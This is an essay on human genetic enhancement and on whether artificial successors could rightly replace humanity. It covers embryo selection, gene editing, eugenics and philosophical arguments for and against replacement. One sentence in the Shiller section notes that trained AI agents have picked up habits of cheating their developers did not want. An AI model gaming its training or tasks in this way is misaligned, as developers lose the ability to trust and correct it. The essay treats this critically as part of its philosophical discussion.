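Most traits that people want to enhance depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up these effects to predict a trait. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produce several embryos, and some companies now score them so that parents can choose. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that one of these companies, Nucleus Genomics, offers predictions of height and intelligence. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organizations have called such promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

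The likely gain in IQ is fairly easy to calculate. Siblings differ in only part of what a score measures, so the expected advantage of the highest-scoring embryo over one picked at random is

gain = 15 × √(r²/2) × k

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and k depends on the number of embryos and is 1.54 for ten. The geneticist Sasha Gusev used 4.9 percent for the scores then available and 14 percent for the best possible score. Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the gain from ten embryos at about 3.5 points with the first figure and 6 with the second. For comparison, one person's results on tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

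The ceiling may be higher than Gusev thinks, because short tests measure intelligence imprecisely, which makes genetic effects look smaller. But the gain grows only with the square root of r², so doubling the ceiling from 14 to 28 percent would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos by only about 40 percent, to about 8.6 IQ points.

Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ ...*, reports a more impressive number from Nucleus, 14 points. If that is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest, parents who pick the highest should expect only about 7 points more than from a random pick, which would on average fall about halfway between the two.

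Selection against disease also has modest effects in most cases. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier researchers predicted too large an effect because they assumed that every transferred embryo becomes a baby. In one example, one parent has schizophrenia, and the couple can expect about four usable embryos, each with a 50 percent chance of leading to a birth. Choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score cuts the child's risk from 7.95 percent to 6.43 percent. About 66 such couples would have to use the method to prevent one case.

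Selecting embryos for one trait can also change another. Gusev estimates that selecting one of ten embryos for longer schooling could raise the risk of bipolar disorder about 1.4 times, based on studies that found a genetic overlap between the two. But *The moderation of genetic risk for ten major psychiatric and substance use disorders*, which covers almost 1.9 million people born in Sweden, found hardly any link between them, and that slight link was in the opposite direction. It found a clearer link with drug and alcohol problems, which were less common in families with a genetic aptitude for schooling. Parents therefore can't yet be sure whether selecting for one trait would raise or lower some other risks.

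Editing genes could do far more than choosing among embryos. Visscher and colleagues say that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. They calculate that editing ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, and of Alzheimer's from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent. They assume that the variants cause the diseases, but most are only known to be associated with them. No one can yet safely edit that many places in an embryo. They think it might become possible in about 30 years, and warn that large changes to one trait will often harm others.

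### Height and health

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how much of them other people have. Height is partly a positional good. A boy who grows ten centimeters taller than he otherwise would may do better at basketball and in dating. If every boy grows ten centimeters taller, their ranking by height stays the same, and they all need more food and longer beds. The same problem arises among trees that compete for light by growing taller.

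Health is different, because a woman whose genes protect her from heart disease gains just as much if her neighbors have the same protection. If the genes protect against an infection, she gains more, because her neighbors are less likely to pass it on.

Greater intelligence can give people an advantage over others, but it can also bring benefits that don't depend on rank. Six extra IQ points would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, but if every child gained six points, the average child would still be at the 50th. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, criticizes embryo-screening companies for pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Harvard would not have more places if all its applicants were more intelligent. But a more intelligent population might also find more cures and make fewer mistakes with its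 medicines, and those benefits would remain even if everyone gained equally.

Competition can make parents buy an enhancement even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Visscher and colleagues expect that countries may face the same pressure if their rivals allow editing for traits such as intelligence. Unequal access also matters for goods that aren't positional, such as health. In Visscher and colleagues' model, inequality in disease risk rises when a small part of the population has edited genes, and falls below its starting level only when more than half does. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

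Enhanced people might outcompete everyone else without being better in any other way. In *The penalty of Adams*, a defense of transhumanism, Ćirković (2026) points out that a cat's place above some birds in the food chain doesn't make mammals superior to birds. The case for calling enhanced people superior has to rest on things like health, understanding and kindness, which would still be worth having if everyone had more of them.

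### Would it be good to become posthuman?

Nick Bostrom makes that case in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). He calls a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. People already value these capacities. Few healthy people want to be frailer, and few music lovers want to appreciate music less. Bostrom sees no reason why the best level of these capacities should be the highest that humans have reached. He asks readers to imagine improving gradually, still healthy long past 100, with a better memory and richer feelings, among friends who are improving too, and most of the steps seem worth taking.

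Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a way to check whether people who disagree are merely attached to what they know. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to have more of some capacity should say whether it would be good to have less. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why humans happen to have the best amount. Sometimes they can, as with memory, since a person who never forgot anything might be unable to get over a loss.

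The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some value is relative to a species. Foot held that a good wolf and a good human each meet the standard for their own kind, whereas Agar is concerned with what it makes sense to want. Humans care about marathons, love affairs and raising children partly because they are human, and a being with a radically different mind might care about none of them. Its life could be excellent by its own standards, but a human who became such a being would give up what makes life worth living now in exchange for things that mean nothing to humans. Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects only the radical kind.

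If Agar is right, radically enhanced people would be different from us, and we would have no reason to want to join them. But children go through this kind of change. A six-year-old may love toy trains and find kissing disgusting, and still has good reason to grow up. Agar can answer that growing up is part of a human life, and that the child has older people to show what adulthood is like. That is a good reason to go slowly and see how each change turns out, but it doesn't show that the later life would be no better. Even if some values are relative to a species, the value of freedom from pain probably isn't.

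### Designing one's children

An adult who takes a drug can stop, but a child whose parents edited its genes had no say. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that such editing would damage the child's freedom. A teenager can argue with her parents about how they raised her and reject what they taught her, but she can't undo their choice of her genes. If they chose them to make her a musician, she may feel that she isn't the sole author of her life. Habermas also thinks people can't be equals if some have designed others. He allows genetic treatment of serious disease, because parents can assume the child would agree to it.

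Nobody chooses their own genes, though, whether or not their parents intervene. Resnik and Vorhaus, in *Genetic modification and genetic determinism*, argue that the objection from freedom assumes that genes determine what a person becomes. A child whose parents chose her for a predicted six extra IQ points can still leave school at 16. But Habermas also worries about how she sees her parents, and she might resent their plan even if it failed. This is a good reason not to design children for a particular career, but a weaker objection to giving a child a healthy heart, which is useful whatever she decides to do.

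In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the parents' attitude. He argues that parents should accept children as gifts, and that the wish to master everything leaves no room for "openness to the unbidden". He also fears that people will lose sympathy for one another. Talented people have a reason to share what they earn from their talent if it is partly luck. But when parents choose their children's talents, the successful may think they owe nothing to anyone. They may also blame the parents of a disabled child for not having chosen differently.

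Parents can love the child they have and still want to change some things. Most do both when they pay for vaccines, braces or piano lessons. Sandel accepts healing because he thinks it restores what nature intended for the child, but natural selection has no intentions, as the APOE gene shows. He may be right that parents would get more blame. His point about the talented is less convincing, because children with edited genes would not have earned them and would owe their talents to luck as much as anyone does now.

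Both philosophers object to how enhanced people would come into existence. Their arguments could succeed even if the enhanced people turned out healthier, wiser and kinder than we are, just as a deception can be wrong even if it leads to the birth of a wonderful child.

### Eugenics

Francis Galton, Charles Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the attempt to breed better humans. Eugenicists divided people into the fit and the unfit, and complained that charity and medicine let the unfit multiply. But if the poor were having more children than the rich, the poor were the fitter group in the biological sense. Eugenicists used "fit" to mean the kinds of people they admired. The word made their preferences sound scientific, so they could treat a low rank as a reason to stop someone from having children.

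Eugenicists also ranked people badly. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck, whom the state called feeble-minded. A social worker had testified that Buck's baby daughter didn't look quite normal, but the girl later made her school's honor roll. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000, and it also murdered disabled patients.

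Visscher and colleagues think that voluntary enhancement can be kept apart from this history if it follows the rules of modern clinical genetics. Under those rules, counselors give information without steering the decision, parents are free to refuse, and the aim is the welfare of the future child rather than the quality of the population. The state doesn't impose an idea of a good life, and no one treats a lower risk of disease as a higher moral worth. Parents can hope their child won't have schizophrenia without thinking that people who have it are worth less.

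Consent doesn't remove every danger. Parents may feel forced to choose what other parents choose, and if most of them avoid a disability, voters may lose interest in helping the people who still have it. But support doesn't have to decline. In Cyprus, screening greatly reduced the number of children born with beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, and the remaining patients had more resources for their care.

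## Would a better successor be entitled to replace humanity?

Even if a successor were healthier, wiser and kinder than present-day humans by a standard everyone accepts, supporters of the successor argument would still have to show that what is better should take over.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can take its place. His argument goes roughly like this:

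1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, aging and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
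4. The Earth's resources are limited, and would support better lives if people spent them on artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, without force or suicide.
6. So once people can build such creatures, they should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises. The second looks optimistic, since training has already given AI agents habits of cheating that their developers didn't want, but we can grant it here.

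Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. To see why he accepts it, suppose a government burns cheap coal for a century. Under another policy, people would have met different partners and had different children, so those born into the hotter world would not exist without the coal. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Yet most people think it is wrong. Shiller infers that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If we shouldn't choose a worse-off population for our own gain, he argues, it is hard to explain why we would have no reason to make a small sacrifice for a better-off one. He adds that most policies do some good and some harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

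This shows that benefits to future people count for something. But the coal policy seems wrong mainly because some people end up badly off. Someone could hold that each generation must leave the next able to live well but has no further duty to make lives as good as possible. Shiller says skeptics might deny that we owe future generations much, which he calls an extreme view. This view is more moderate, and if it is right, his conclusion doesn't follow as long as human descendants can expect good lives.

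Shiller reasons impartially, counting well-being equally whoever has it. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with 50 units of welfare each or 30 billion artificial minds with 90 each. Anyone who simply adds up welfare will choose the artificial minds, by 2,700 billion units to 500 billion. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, believe it can even be a duty to end a worthwhile life to create another, as Nebel (2021) notes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. Shiller, by contrast, rules out killing and expects the last humans to have their artificial children for company. But he finds it about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room.

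The same reasoning gives strange results when applied within humanity. Finland often comes first in international surveys of life satisfaction. If Finnish children can expect the best lives, an impartial planner might ask everyone else to stop having children and leave the world to Finns. Shiller could reply that improving conditions elsewhere would be easier than replacing the people who live there. That may be true, but few people would accept the plan even if it did raise total well-being.

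He answers several other objections well. If struggle makes life meaningful, he says, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it. He also points out that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so they will appreciate financial security later. If diversity matters, artificial minds could vary more than human ones, and people could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

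Shiller says replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do", but he adds that humanity might do nothing wrong by refusing, and that people may have a right to natural children regardless. Giving a kidney to a stranger is also good and decent, but the stranger isn't entitled to take it. Even if all of Shiller's premises are true, they give humans a reason to make way without entitling successors to replace them.

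### Do humans matter more to us?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), rejects the idea that we should justify our concern for humans from a viewpoint outside human life. If the universe has no point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, though people once believed they had a special place in the scheme of things. Rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building need no further facts before trying to save them. Humans matter more to us, which is reason enough to act even if they don't matter more to the universe.

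Peter Singer thinks the seriousness of killing a being should depend on traits such as self-awareness, not on its species. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. He argues that anyone who answers that a world with self-aware beings is simply better is relying on the cosmic ranking that both sides were supposed to have given up. This is inadequate as a reply to Singer, because he bases his view on suffering, which is bad for the one who suffers whether or not it has cosmic importance.

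Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. After studying human history, they might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better without us. People who accept only reasons that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

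A white racist could ask the same question. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports Julian Savulescu's complaint that Williams underestimated how similar preferring one's species is to racism. Williams had already answered that racists rarely treated race as a sufficient reason. They falsely claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims served to protect the racists' own position. By contrast, people save humans from fires without making any such claim. But a racist who dropped the false claims and said only that white people matter more to him would be no less wrong, though more honest.

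Williams also pointed out that animals can't take part in discussions about how humans should treat them, whereas people of other races can. This difference is real, but it wouldn't apply to artificial successors, who could also take part. Williams accepted that intelligent aliens would raise an entirely new question.

A better defense limits what loyalty can justify. Parents may feed their own child before a neighbor's, but they may not take the neighbor's food. White rule in South Africa went far beyond favoring friends, because it took land, votes and freedom from other people. Limited in this way, loyalty to humanity allows people to refuse to die out for a better successor, but not to enslave one.

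### Cohen on keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias toward keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you have treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. Someone who replaces humans to raise total welfare treats them as containers for welfare in the same way. In a passage that *Question of Conservatism* (2008) quotes, Cohen admitted that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

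The post accepts that people don't want to exchange their loved ones for strangers with whom they would have even better relationships. But it treats this reluctance as a fortunate bias that comes from love, and denies that it reveals a principle about valuable things in general. Nebel gives cases in which such a principle looks wrong. We have no reason to prolong a pleasant sensation if a slightly better one could replace it, or to preserve every sandcastle forever. If an ancient college turned itself into a record label, a conservative should want to restore the college, but Cohen's principle supports keeping the record label if it has any value of its own.

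These objections are weaker when applied to people. Nothing is good or bad for a sandcastle, so it loses nothing by disappearing. Nebel therefore proposes conserving valuable beings whose lives can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. This implies that killing people to make room for better ones is wrong. It gives much less reason to preserve humanity as a species, because if people die naturally and nobody has children, nobody's life has been cut short to make room for a replacement.

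Cohen's bias isn't absolute either, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which his essay appeared. In the example above, the artificial population has 5.4 times as much welfare as the human one, so someone who gave existing welfare five times as much weight would still choose replacement. The bias would also favor keeping artificial minds once they existed, even if people later found a way to make better ones.

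Utilitarians and others who judge acts by their results may not need Cohen's principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that they can explain many of his cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. A perfect copy of the Parthenon would lack the original's history, just as new minds would lack humanity's. On this view, the loss of humanity counts against replacing it, but a large enough benefit could outweigh that loss.

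### Why should humanity continue?

Extinction may be so terrible because no other humans would live on after the people who die. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, but others will live on after them.

One common reason for thinking human extinction would be bad is that it would prevent vast numbers of happy lives. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts this with the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. Happy artificial lives might do just as well on the first view, but the second calls for sustaining humanity, which they can't do unless they are part of it.

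Frick's answer raises the problem of what counts as humanity. *‘Humanity’* notes that he leaves open what humanity's survival would involve, and doubts that most people use the word to mean only all living humans. If people mean science, music and friendship, a successor might continue those. If they mean the biological species, a successor wouldn't count as humanity, but it is less obvious why a species should be worth sustaining regardless of what it does. Shiller's token communities are also a difficulty for Frick, because a few million people might be enough to keep humanity in existence.

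Frick also assumes that people who never come into existence have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If they are right, extinction would be worse than Frick thinks, but Shiller could say that unbuilt artificial minds have claims too.

Samuel Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, starts from what people already value. In her review of the book, Hilary Greaves lists four kinds of reasons he gives for caring about future generations: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Many activities are worthwhile partly because humanity will outlast us, which gives us reasons of interest. Scheffler had earlier asked readers to imagine living a normal life while knowing that everyone on Earth would die 30 days after they did. In that situation, a researcher working on a cancer treatment that would take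 50 years to develop would have little reason to continue.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher uses this idea to argue for creating artificial offspring, which he says could carry on after us and make our lives more meaningful. His argument works for some projects. For example, artificial minds might understand a mathematician's proof better than humans ever did. It doesn't work for a cancer researcher, whose treatment is for human bodies, or for a grandmother who hopes her village will go on dancing at weddings. Reasons based on love are even harder to transfer to a successor, because someone who loves humanity wants more than for something lovable to exist.

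But Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue depend on attachments that most people have today but their descendants might lack. Someone who feels closer to an AI than to other people may find these reasons weak, and many people in a generation raised by artificial companions might feel that way.

### What living people are owed

Rights protect people whether or not anyone loves them. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. If saving five existing people doesn't justify the killing, creating better lives is unlikely to justify it. For the same reason, a government may not sterilize its citizens to make room for happier minds. A majority vote wouldn't change this, because voters can give up their own chance to have children but not anyone else's.

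Rights have limits, though. Governments take land for dams and pay the owners, and many philosophers think a great enough good could justify infringing more serious rights. More importantly, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years. Their rights limit how a replacement could happen, but don't obviously require that any humans exist afterward.

Machines could also displace people without breaking any law. Suppose a field earns its owner 500 dollars a year from wheat, and an AI company would pay 5,000 to cover it with solar panels, so the owner sells. If this happened everywhere, food would become too expensive for people with nothing to sell that the machines would buy, even though each sale was voluntary. Property rights alone wouldn't protect these people, who would also need a right to food or enough political power to keep some land for farming.

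### Gradual change and dying out

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery says she prefers her own kind much as she prefers her family, without claiming that biological humans have a special objective value. She wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could replace them. She does accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. Her rough model for this is chimps evolving into humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet.

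Her post started a long debate on LessWrong, an online forum. One commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so an innate preference isn't necessarily one we should act on. He is right, but people who examine their love for their families usually decide to keep it. Another commenter asked whether "my kind" means shared DNA, shared culture or an unbroken line of descent. Many people would count an adopted grandchild as their own, so DNA can't be the whole answer, and an artificial child might qualify under some of the other definitions.

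Gradual change could also end somewhere nobody at the start would have accepted. If each generation keeps 95 percent of its parents' values, only about 8 percent of the original values remain after 50 generations. One commenter said that his younger self fought changes he now fully endorses, so whether someone endorses a change can depend on when you ask. The result might resemble the llamas' planet. The slow route is still better because the people at each stage keep their lives and their children, and can stop if they dislike where things are going. They lose that protection if competition forces every family to accept the next change.

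Voluntary dying out also respects each person's choices, but it would be hard to complete. Shiller suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the last. If each were 70 percent as large, 8 billion people would become about a million after 25 generations, or some 750 years. But selection favors people who keep having large families. If 1 percent of people wanted large families, their numbers grew by 20 percent a generation, and their children shared their outlook, they would outnumber everyone else after nine generations. Soon afterward the human population would start to grow again. Completing the replacement would then require stopping them from having children, and the process would no longer be voluntary.

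### Room for both

If a successor's life would be very good, that is a reason to create it. It becomes a reason to remove humans only if the successor and humans can't coexist, which is why Shiller needs his premise about limited resources. In the example with 30 billion artificial minds, keeping a tenth of the Earth's resources for 1 billion humans would give a total of 2,480 billion units of welfare, or 92 percent of what full replacement would achieve.

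A tenth of the Earth would be a poor deal for humanity, but the Earth isn't the only place successors could live. It catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and minds that needed no air, soil or water could use some of the rest while humans kept the planet. An impartial planner who cared only about total welfare might still want the Earth as well. But taking it would add so little to the total that even a slight weight for loyalty, existing value or the rights of the living would outweigh the gain.

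One LessWrong commenter proposed a larger division, in which people with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light-years and those who want to maximize value impartially would get the rest. Another commenter objected that dividing territory doesn't settle disputes about what happens on the other side. Someone who thinks factory farming is terrible wouldn't be satisfied to learn that a distant galaxy is full of vegans. Similarly, people would have reason to object if their artificial neighbors tortured minds they had created.

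Coexistence also requires creating successors with care, because they would have interests too. Many people think that nobody is wronged if a happy being is never created. On that view, humans could take their time without treating unbuilt minds unfairly. But once the minds existed, it would be unjust to switch them off merely because sharing had become inconvenient. If they had a higher moral status than humans, they might have first claim to a scarce resource in an emergency, though not to everything humans own.

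Political power would be harder to share than sunlight. If 30 billion artificial minds and 8 billion humans each had one vote, the artificial minds could decide every election, and if a mind could copy itself, its copies might vote too. Denying all artificial minds a vote would look much like the ways humans have excluded one another. People would have to settle rules for copying and voting before creating such minds, while they could still decide not to create them.
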